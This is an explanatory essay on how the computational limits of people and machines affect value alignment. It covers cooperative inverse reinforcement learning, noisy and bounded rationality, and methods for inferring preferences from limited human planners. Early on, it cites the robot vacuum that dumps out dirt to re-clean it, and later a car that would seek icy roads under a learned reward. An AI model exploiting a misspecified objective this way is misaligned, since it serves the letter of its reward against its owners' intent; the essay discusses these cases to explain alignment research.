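# How the computational limits of people and machines change what value alignment requires

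## What value alignment is, and what it means to reason with limited computation

Value alignment is the match between what a machine acts to bring about and what the people it serves want. The concern goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot interrupt should first make sure its purpose is the one they intend. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the warning and adds a textbook example. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot's best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

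Value alignment is difficult partly because values are hard to write down, and partly because people and machines have limited computation. People lack the time and memory to work out what would serve them best, so their choices imperfectly reflect what they want. No machine is fast enough to examine every course of action. The effect of these limits is easiest to see by comparison with a world where neither people nor machines have them.

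### The ideal case

Suppose a person always picks whatever serves her best, and a machine can compute the best action for any objective. The machine can then observe her choices, infer the reward function she is maximising, and maximise it for her. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour.

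Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a toy example small enough to work out by hand. A person needs paperclips and staples. Her preference between them is a number θ between 0 and 1, and a pile of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely, and it sees what she makes before it acts.

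If θ is 0.2, a staple is worth four times as much to her as a paperclip. Two staples are worth 1.6 to her, one of each is worth 1.0, and two paperclips are worth 0.4, so she makes two staples. A robot programmed to assume she chooses perfectly infers that θ is below 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot which will learn nothing more should act as if θ were the average of its remaining estimates. Here that average is 0.25, so the robot should make 90 staples. They are worth 72 to her, the most the robot could have given her, even though it never learned that θ was exactly 0.2.

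### What breaks when the assumptions go

If the person is limited, she may be in a hurry and make two paperclips without stopping to compare. By the same reasoning, the robot infers that θ is above 0.5, acts on an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 18 to her. The robot observed her and maximised correctly, but its inference was wrong because it assumed she would never make such a choice.

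A machine with limited computation often cannot find the action that maximises its objective. It can easily compare three possible actions, but most problems are far larger. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave the example of a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to do it. Limited computation also makes it harder to infer a person's reward function. To test a candidate reward function against someone's behaviour, the machine has to work out what a person with that reward function would have done, which is itself a planning problem.

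A slightly wrong objective is a worse failure because every step after the error can work perfectly. For example, "dirt cleaned up" is close to what the owner of a robot vacuum wants. A clumsy robot with that objective would probably just clean the floor. It takes a fairly good planner to discover that it can clean up more dirt by dumping out what it has collected and cleaning it up again.

### A person who errs at random

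The usual repair for the inference step is to build mistakes into the model of the person. Under noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality (the name comes from a distribution in statistical mechanics), people pick better options more often, and the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(\text{option}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of the option})$$

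*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment. A higher β means fewer errors. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows towards infinity the chance of choosing the best one approaches 100%. For the person with θ = 0.2, β = 1 gives a 54% chance of two staples, 30% of one of each and 16% of two paperclips. At β = 5 these chances are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%.

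β also governs how much a single choice counts as evidence. When she makes two paperclips, a robot that assumes β = 1 should raise the odds of θ = 0.8 against θ = 0.2 by a factor of 3.3. With β = 5 the factor is about 400. The β = 1 robot still gets it wrong after one slip: its average estimate comes out near 0.65, and above 5/9 paperclips are the best thing to make. But suppose it can keep watching. One ordinary choice of staples brings the estimate back to 0.5, and a second brings it to about 0.38, low enough for the robot to make staples. A robot that assumed perfect choice would have ruled out her true θ at the first slip, for good.

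This only works if the slips are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. They are swayed by how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Many of the decisions they face are also computationally intractable, so nobody could be choosing optimally apart from random errors. For example, if the paperclip press is nearer the door and she uses it whenever she is rushed, watching her longer will make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

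Current practice relies on the same modelling assumption. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements of an AI's outputs, then trains the AI to score highly on that model. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the method assumes that those judgements come from people who approximately maximise a reward.

### Bounded rationality, bounded optimality, resource rationality

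Noise describes the choices of a limited person without explaining them. Researchers who want an explanation use several terms that sound alike.

Bounded rationality is the oldest and loosest of the terms for reasoning with limited computation. It means choosing with limited time, memory, attention or computing power, so that one may miss the best option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon wanted in 1955 to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who has seven gambles to choose from and wants to win at least $5. She may take the second, whose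 payoffs all lie between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five.

Satisficing describes much real behaviour, but it leaves open how good "good enough" should be. Theorists could calculate the best threshold for certain problems. Russell and Subramanian objected that this approach still took the agent's design as given and produced no general prescription.

Russell and Subramanian's own answer was bounded optimality, a standard for programs. For a given machine and environment, the bounded-optimal program is the one that behaves best out of all the programs the machine could run. Older standards in AI required the best action, or the best sequence of computations leading up to an action. Russell and Subramanian argued that no program can meet these standards, because finding the best action takes time, and so does finding the best way to look for it. But a program can meet the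 standard of bounded optimality, since at least one of the programs a given machine can run must be the best or tied for best. A bounded-optimal agent can still play poor chess if its hardware allows nothing better.

Resource rationality carries this idea over to people. Lieder and Griffiths define a resource-rational mind as the best of the minds that a given brain could implement. For a single decision, this becomes a rule for choosing among heuristics, the mental shortcuts h that the brain is able to execute:

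$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big(\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]\big)$$

Time and attention spent on one decision are not available for the next. For the person in a hurry, the best and worst choices differ in value by 1.2. If the time and attention needed to compare them are worth more than that to her, perhaps because someone is waiting, then it is resource-rational to grab whatever is nearest. A robot that treats her choice of paperclips as a fact about θ mistakes her saving time and attention for a preference for paperclips.

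Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved this equation already and left people with a stock of simple rules, so nobody has to solve it in their head. They admit that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that they sometimes treat their method for building models as a claim about human nature, and he wants the two kept apart. The evidence is mixed. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) reports that players spend longer on a move when they stand to gain more from thinking about it. But Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people making simple perceptual judgements, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.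 It seems safest to treat resource rationality as a better first guess than perfect choice, though it can still be wrong about a given person.

### Decision quality and two measures of loss

Decision quality is how well a machine finds actions that score high on the objective it was given. A machine can have high decision quality and a bad objective. Whether that combination hurts people depends on which of two baselines their outcome is compared with. The shortfall is the gap between what people get and the best the machine could have given them. Net harm is how much worse off people are than they would be without the machine, and it is zero if they are no worse off.

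The office example shows the difference between the two. After the hurried person makes her two paperclips, two robots could both act on the mistaken estimate of 0.75. The weaker one would search badly and settle for 50 of each, while the stronger one would find the action that scores highest on the estimate.

| | Makes | Score on its own estimate | Worth to her | Shortfall | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
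| Weaker robot | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 22 | 0 |
| Stronger robot | 90 paperclips | 67.5 | 18 | 54 | 0 |

Better decisions raise the shortfall from 22 to 54. Net harm stays at zero, because without a robot she would have had only the two paperclips she made herself. In this game the robot can only add to her supplies. If it could also melt down staples she already owned to make wire for its paperclips, it might leave her with less than she began with, and net harm would no longer be zero.

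Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure performance by regret, the difference between the value the robot would produce if it knew θ and the value it produces with its estimate of θ. Because regret measures only a shortfall from what the robot could have produced, a machine with large regret can still be one that everyone is glad to have.

### The Russell grant

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on bounded optimality, combined these ideas in a research proposal. The grant page, Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, lists the amount as $342,727 and is dated February 2023, but the award dates from 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced the 37 winning teams on 1 July of that year, and Russell's project summary appears in the institute's launch announcement for the same round, *$11M AI safety research program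 launched*.

Russell starts from the observation that AI research has concentrated on decision-making capability, by which he means what decision quality means here. With an aligned objective, more of it can bring tremendous benefits, and with a misaligned one it may make things worse. He set four objectives:

1. to create a mathematical framework for fundamental questions of value alignment;
2. to develop and test methods for aligning a machine's values with those of people;
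3. to understand how the degree of alignment, the machine's decision-making capability and the potential loss to the human depend on one another;
4. to understand what the computational limitations of humans and machines imply for value alignment.

The fourth objective applies to both people and machines. Russell remarks that our failure to cure cancer is no evidence that we do not really care about curing it. An observer who assumed that people choose perfectly, and who could see a route to a cure, would have to conclude that they do not much want one. The robot made the same mistake about the paperclips, on a smaller scale. A machine that reasons about human preferences must also practise metareasoning, which means deciding how long to think, and about what, before acting.

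### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell planned to build the project around a game-theoretic extension of IRL. The result was *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, lists among the grant's publications. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human observes θ, a parameter of the reward, and the robot does not, though both know the prior probability of each of its possible values. At every step, both players see the state of the world, each takes an action and sees the other's, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), which depends on the state s, the two actions and θ.

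CIRL addresses two flaws that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in plain IRL. First, a robot that adopted the human's reward function as its own after watching her make coffee would try to get coffee for itself. In CIRL the robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, so it makes coffee for her. Second, IRL assumes that the human acts as if no one were watching. In CIRL she and the robot play the same game, so she has a reason to teach it.

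The office example shows how strong that reason is. Let θ be 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better. A perfect chooser who ignores the robot makes two staples, and the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 of reward on her own turn, but a robot that can interpret her choice then makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a net gain of about 4. For any θ below 0.5, making one of each reduces the reward from her own turn by 1 − 2θ and raises the reward from the robot's turn by 90θ − 40. These amounts are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, so by symmetry she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Even someone who never errs will therefore make choices while teaching that look like errors to an observer who assumes she is not teaching.

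Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions and no human subjects. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good spots. The robot did better after the instructive demonstrations on every measure they used, including regret. They then varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the demonstrator to be, a setting that corresponds to β. Regret was lowest in the middle of the range, because a robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and one that assumes perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path.

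The definition of the game puts no limit on either player's computing power. An optimal solution is the best pair of strategies that the human and robot could follow if they coordinated perfectly in advance. For general cooperative games with private information, finding this pair is intractable in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL is exponentially easier, because θ is the only private information and the robot's current estimate of it captures everything relevant in the history. They add that the reduced problem may still be very hard. The human has to do some of the computation too, because to know that one of each is the right choice at θ = 0.49, she has to predict how the robot will interpret that choice.

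## Inferring what people want when they cannot think everything through

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell discusses Lee Sedol's March 2016 match against DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Lee, one of the strongest Go players in the world, lost four of the five games. He played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and AlphaGo could sometimes detect this. An observer who assumed that Lee always chose the best move for his purposes would have to infer that he wanted to lose. Russell concludes that Lee wanted to win but could not compute enough to find the right move every time.

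Russell cares about such cases because he wants machines to learn people's preferences by watching them. The last of his three principles for designing AI, as listed in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. But an observer needs some idea of how Lee chooses his moves to infer from them that he wants to win. One such idea is the Boltzmann model, in which people usually pick better options and otherwise err at random. It can account for an occasional slip, but a player who cannot search deeply enough makes a different kind of error, going wrong again and again in the same sort of position.

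### Why watching for longer can make the answer worse

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two paths. The left path gives her 1 point at once, and the right path gives her a reward several steps later that is worth 3 points to her. She can look only two steps ahead, so she sees 1 point on the left and 0 on the right.

An observer wants to know whether the distant reward is worth 3 points to her or nothing, and starts with even odds. It uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and assumes that she can see to the end of both paths. The chance that she goes left is then

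$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{worth } 3) = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^3} \approx 0.12 \qquad P(\text{left} \mid \text{worth } 0) = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.73$$

Each time she goes left, the observer's odds that the reward is worth nothing to her rise by a factor of 0.73/0.12, or about 6.1. After five lefts in a row, the odds are about 8,700 to 1, and the observer is nearly certain of the wrong answer.

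Someone who also values the distant reward at 3, but who can see both paths to the end and errs only at random, goes left 12% of the time. Each left choice multiplies the observer's odds of the wrong answer by the same factor of 6.1, but each right choice multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 3.3. On average, each of this person's choices multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 2.3. The short-sighted person goes left 73% of the time, and her average choice multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 2.7. After 20 of her choices, the odds of the wrong answer will typically exceed 500 million to 1.

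Random errors average out because the observer's model already predicts how often they occur. Short foresight produces far more lefts than the model predicts, and the observer can explain them only by changing its estimate of what she wants.

Now give the observer a second possibility to consider. It starts with an even chance that she sees the whole of both paths and an even chance that she sees only two steps. After five lefts, it has four explanations to compare:

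| Distant reward is worth | She sees | Chance of one left | Chance of five lefts | Probability after five lefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | the whole path | 0.12 | 0.00002 | under 0.01% |
| 3 | two steps | 0.73 | 0.21 | about 33% |
| 0 | the whole path | 0.73 | 0.21 | about 33% |
| 0 | two steps | 0.73 | 0.21 | about 33% |

The odds that the reward is worth nothing to her are now only 2 to 1, and they will stay there however many more times she goes left. This ceiling depends on how likely the observer thought short foresight was to begin with. If it had started at 10%, the odds would level off near 10 to 1, and at 1%, near 100 to 1. So even a small allowance for human limits keeps the observer from becoming very confident in a wrong conclusion.

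It does not give the observer the right answer, though, and neither would more of the same evidence. Which situations the observer sees can matter more than how many. If the reward were only two steps away, she could see it, and she would go right 88% of the time if it was worth 3 to her and 27% of the time if it was worth nothing. If she went right three times in a row, odds of 2 to 1 against the correct answer would become about 18 to 1 in its favour.

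To use this approach outside a toy example, researchers have to say what the limit is. They write a program that turns a reward function and a limit into behaviour, run it for many combinations of the two, and weigh each combination by how well it predicts what the person did:

$$P(\text{reward}, \text{limit} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{reward}, \text{limit}) \times P(\text{reward}, \text{limit})$$

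The methods below apply this idea, in full or in part, to different limits.

### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values. The paper models people who have false beliefs about the world and whose priorities change as a reward gets nearer.

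They model the changing priorities with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. If k = 1 and the delay is in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 is now worth $3.44 to her and the $100 is worth $3.23. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

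In the test case, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café for lunch, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. This could happen if a donut is worth 6 to her and the café meal 10, k = 1, and the donut shop is four steps from her starting point and the café six. At the start, the donut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal for 10/7 = 1.4, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for 6 and the meal, still two steps away, for 10/3 = 3.3. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she plans as if her later self will weigh things the way she does now. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees what would happen at the door and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

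An observer can use this reasoning in reverse to infer what Alice wants from what she does. If a donut is worth 6 to her, she would have set off for the café only if the meal were worth more than 8.4, and given in to the donut only if the meal were worth less than 18. So her stop at the donut shop is evidence that she prefers the café, though not by a huge margin. An observer who ignored temptation would instead infer that she prefers donuts.

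In the full model, a candidate person has a set of beliefs, a utility for each restaurant, a value of k, a noise level, and a type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). For each combination in a grid, the program computes the probability of the observed walk. Often several combinations explain the walk well. Suppose Beth's detour takes her past a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If she did know, her walk gives no evidence about whether she likes noodles.

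Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman constructed the walks themselves, so the walks did not reflect any real person's preferences. In one test, the walker ate donuts at two of three lunches and took the detour to the café for the other. Their model, which allowed priorities to change, gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A model that assumed fixed priorities inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

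They then asked people to judge the same walks. In the largest of the three experiments, 120 participants first saw two episodes that suggested the walker preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the three-lunch test, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Participants were not simply counting lunches, though, since a count would have favoured donuts. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field also needs a standard other than human judgement for checking such algorithms.

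In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Evans discussed what remained unsolved. A model can include a predictable pattern such as changing priorities, but Evans thought it difficult or even impossible in general to tell which actions come from biases and which from values. He gave the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead at the last minute. That could be a bias, or the person could value living for the moment, and there is a proof that such questions cannot be decided from behaviour alone.

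### Search that stops early

Lee Sedol knew where the stones were and was not tempted away from winning, but he could not search far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modeled this limit in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

Their simulated person plans all the way to a distant goal only when that is easy. She searches outward from where she is, examines possible future states one at a time, and favours those that look close to the goal. Before each search, the program randomly draws a limit on how many states she may examine, which averaged about 38 in the main experiments. When she reaches the limit, she acts on her partial plan, and she searches again when she finishes it or something unexpected happens. So she can waste a key or walk into a dead end while sincerely trying to reach her goal.

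To infer the goal, the observer keeps a population of hypothetical people, each with a partial plan. The main tests used ten for each possible goal. When the real person moves, the observer gives more weight to the hypothetical people whose plans predicted the move and less to the rest. It extends a hypothetical person's plan only when the real person reaches the end of it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes much more computation, because the observer must solve the whole problem for every candidate goal before it can interpret the first move.

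In one test task, someone walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Doors block the way, and each key works only once. In one example, the person wants the blue gem and uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to it, without realising that she also needs two other keys. She can then no longer reach the gem. A goal-recognition method that assumes goals are always achievable cannot explain her actions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method infers that she wants the blue gem.

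Eight people watched ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the goal as each path unfolded. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann-based method. The Boltzmann method did this badly even though it had the unfair advantage of being given the full paths in advance, which let it concentrate its computing on the states they passed through. On one path, the person turned back to fetch a second key that she needed for the blue gem. The human judges and the new method switched to blue. The Boltzmann method stayed with yellow, because under random noise a person is fairly likely to take a step and then undo it.

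The accuracy tests used simulated people. By the time the simulated person was three quarters of the way along her path, the methods ranked the true goal first this often:

| Task | Possible goals | Interrupted search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
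| Recognising a cyberattack | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than guessing on the gems and the cyberattacks, mostly because its calculations did not converge on these larger problems. In the gem maze, they had not converged even after the method had visited 250,000 states, while the new method visited about 2,100. On the taxi task, which was small enough for the calculations to converge, the Boltzmann method was more accurate than the new one by this stage. The clearest advantage of modelling an interrupted planner in these tests is that the observer can interrupt its own planning too.

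Most of the simulated errors also came from the planner that the method assumes, so the test favoured the method. As a check, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recorded five people, who produced 30 paths each. The method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% with the blocks. These results are encouraging, but five people are only enough for a pilot study.

### A hidden thinking budget

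How far people search varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) therefore treats the amount of thinking as a hidden quantity that the observer estimates together with the reward.

The motivating example is a maze with a blue star and an orange star. Someone heads for the orange star when both are available, so she seems to like it more. In a second maze, the orange star is just as far away but the route is harder to find, and she goes for the blue one. A Boltzmann model must predict the same choices in both mazes, because it makes the probability of an action depend on how good the action is, not on how hard it is to discover that. But both choices make sense if she can search only a limited number of positions. An assistant that accounted for this limit could give her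 a hint about the first turn instead of concluding that she now prefers the blue star.

The method works in steps. Each person has a probability distribution over budgets, which starts out unknown. At every move, the person draws a budget from it, runs a search algorithm for that long, and acts on the result. The observer looks for the rewards and budget distributions that make all the recorded moves most probable:

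$$P(\text{move}) = \sum_{b} P(\text{budget} = b) \times P(\text{move} \mid \text{reward}, \text{search stopped after } b \text{ steps})$$

The observer can test every possible budget with a single search, run at the largest budget, because Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search to depth 20, for example, produces the answers for depths 1 to 19 along the way.

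They first tested the method on five simulated agents, which searched 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. In positions the observer had not seen, the method predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed everyone searched 20 steps ahead. Guessing randomly among the four directions would be right about 25% of the time, so on this measure the two models that were wrong about how the agents planned did worse than guessing.

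The method also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model showed no significant difference between an agent that looked one step ahead and one that looked twenty. But 44% is still a modest score. Since the inferred budgets were nearly right, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining mistakes came from errors in the inferred rewards. The observer learned how the agents think more accurately than what they want, which is the opposite of what value alignment needs.

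Their other two tests used human data. One was a colour game, with 46,994 rounds from 948 games between pairs of people. A speaker sees three colour patches and must describe one so that a listener picks it. If two patches are purplish, "purple" is not much help, and a speaker who thinks about how the listener will interpret the word may say "blue" instead. The budget here is the number of steps of "she will think that I mean" reasoning the speaker goes through. The other test was predicting people's next moves in chess.

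Jacob and colleagues report that across their tasks the method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and that the inferred budgets correlated with player skill and task difficulty. The chess result comes closest in this literature to testing Russell's point about Lee Sedol. In the model, every player is assumed to want to win, and weaker play results from a smaller budget, so the result does not test whether the observer could have worked out that chess players want to win.

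Treating people's errors as random noise is still reasonable when the task is easy to think through. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a robot system that watches a person do a chore one to three times, generates possible descriptions of what she was trying to do, and scores each by how rational her actions would have been if it were true. The scoring assumes Boltzmann errors in both her choice of plan and her movements. After one demonstration, the system's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of comparison systems without this scoring, and after three it was 28 points higher. Putting a spatula in a pot takes little foresight, so modeling the person's foresight would probably add little.

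### Leaving things out of the picture

A person can also save effort by thinking about a simpler problem than the one in front of her. Cognitive scientists call one account of this value-guided construal. A construal is the set of details that she includes in her mental picture of the situation, and the theory predicts that she will choose the picture with the best balance of usefulness and simplicity:

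$$\text{value of a picture} = \text{reward from acting on it} - \text{number of objects in it}$$

For example, a driver who wants to overtake needs to think about the car in front of her and any car in the passing lane. If she leaves out the car in the passing lane, she may hit it. A car parked at the roadside makes no difference to her best action, so thinking about it takes effort for no benefit. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) registered their predictions in advance and tested the theory on people who planned routes through mazes. The theory explained which obstacles people were aware of and could later recall. This is evidence about how people plan, and it gives an observer a realistic model of planning to use when inferring what people want from what they do.

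*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through a building, which is unlocked. She does not realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will infer that she prefers fast food.

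They turned the story into a grid with two goals, pink and yellow, and large blocks in the way. Some blocks had notches that people could walk through. One simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the notches and treated every block as solid. In one of three grids, she could reach the pink goal without using a notch, and she did. In the other two she could not, so she went to yellow. An ordinary method that inferred only her reward concluded with high confidence that she preferred yellow, because she went there twice and to pink only once. A method that inferred both her reward and her picture of the grid correctly concluded that she preferred pink. The grid where she could reach pink revealed her preference, as moving the distant reward closer did in the two-path example.

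One hundred people judged the same walks. In the hard case, where the walker preferred pink and ignored the notches, 70% correctly identified her preference, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the other three cases. Rane and colleagues report a correlation of 0.970 between human judgements and the joint method, against 0.757 for the reward-only method. Each correlation is based on only four cases, so the reward-only method's confident mistake in the hard case is better evidence than the difference between the correlations. The walkers were simulated, and the researchers had programmed the joint method to treat notches as the thing a person might overlook. They acknowledge that the real world has countless features that people might overlook.

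They also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by getting the person's picture wrong. Let T be how the world really responds to actions and T̃ how the person thinks it does. The gap between the value achieved by an observer who models her picture and one who does not is at most

$$\frac{\gamma \, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

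|R|<sub>max</sub> is the size of the largest possible reward, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much the future counts. The last term is the largest disagreement between her picture and reality across all states s and actions a. The fraction grows quickly as the future counts for more, from 90 times the largest reward when γ is 0.9 to 9,900 times when γ is 0.99. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, not its usual size. Still, a small misunderstanding about what a person knows may matter a great deal when the decisions have long-term consequences.

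### What a driver does not notice

People also have habits of attention that have little to do with the task at hand. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota looks out for ice, and someone from southern California may not. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) added such habits to value-guided construal and tried to infer them from driving.

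In the model, each kind of object has a weight that makes the driver more or less likely to notice it. If the weight for ice is −10, she is more likely than not to take a patch of ice into account only if it affects her expected reward by more than 11 points (10 for the habit and 1 for the mental effort). She picks her picture of the road at the start and then drives perfectly, as if anything missing from the picture did not exist. The observer considers every picture she might have had, computes how probable each would make her route, and finds the weights that best explain all her routes together.

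The first tests used a small grid in which reaching the destination earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100, and hitting a traffic cone loses 10. A car that drives on ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and recorded 125 trips from each. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weights for parked cars were much harder to recover. Overlooking a parked car can lose so many points that drivers took account of the ones that mattered, whatever their habits. So an observer learns about people's blind spots mainly from low-stakes mistakes, and learns least about the blind spots that people rarely act on because the stakes are too high.

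They then tested whether an observer needs a model of attention, or whether some reward function could reproduce the same driving without one. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave a standard method the true rewards, so it only had to fit a bonus for driving on ice, the driver's noise level, her rate of random choices and how much she discounted the future. None of the combinations they fitted reproduced the behaviour. The original driver crossed two ice patches between the cones about equally often. The best-fitting imitation crossed the first and mostly avoided the second, and was noisy enough that it sometimes never reached the destination.

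Another reward function might still fit better, because the fitted family was small. A reward with a separate value for every square of road, for example, would have more freedom to match the data. But it would be a strange description of a driver who had not noticed the ice, and it would be dangerous to act on. The standard method can explain driving on ice only by adding noise or by making ice attractive, and a car that adopted a reward for ice would look for icy roads on the driver's behalf.

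The last experiment used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recordings from real roads. The surrounding cars followed paths that people had driven, but the driver under study was again a simulation, a trained driving program that could see only one other vehicle at a time. Banerjee and colleagues could reliably recover the habits of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. In all these tests, the observer already knew the reward. The researchers leave to future work tests on human drivers and the harder problem of inferring both what drivers want and what they overlook at the same time.

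### Foresight that changes with the situation

The two-path example assumed that a person always looks two steps ahead, but how far people look ahead varies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure and stopped exploring a line of action once it led to a large loss. The paper's method infers a reward while letting the depth of planning change from moment to moment.

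It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one program learns to tell people's actions from simulated ones, and the reward function is derived from what it learns. A simulated person trains on that reward until her actions are hard to tell from the real ones. Kim, Jeong and colleagues train several simulated people on the same reward. Each adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. Another program sets how much weight each simulated person gets in each situation.

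All the behaviour came from people. In one task, 52 participants guided a simulated pedestrian across a road within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 participants drove along a simulated three-lane highway and overtook other cars. The researchers kept some roads and traffic scenarios out of the training data and measured how often each method's top prediction matched what the person did there:

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
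|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For pedestrians, a single fixed depth produced most of the improvement over the standard method, while for drivers most of it came from letting the depth change with the situation. The best predictions came from programs that copied people's actions without inferring what they wanted, so predictive accuracy is a poor measure of whether a method has correctly inferred anyone's values. Copying is not a substitute for knowing someone's preferences, because a machine that copies a person will also copy her mistakes.

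There is only weak evidence that the inferred depth reflects something real about each person. Pedestrians whose depth varied more tended to report less anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.30 and lost statistical significance once Kim and colleagues controlled for task performance. More impulsive people showed a larger increase in depth near other vehicles on the highway, but this measure changed considerably when the researchers retrained the model from a different random start. On the pedestrian task, the relationship with impulsivity was in the opposite direction and not significant.

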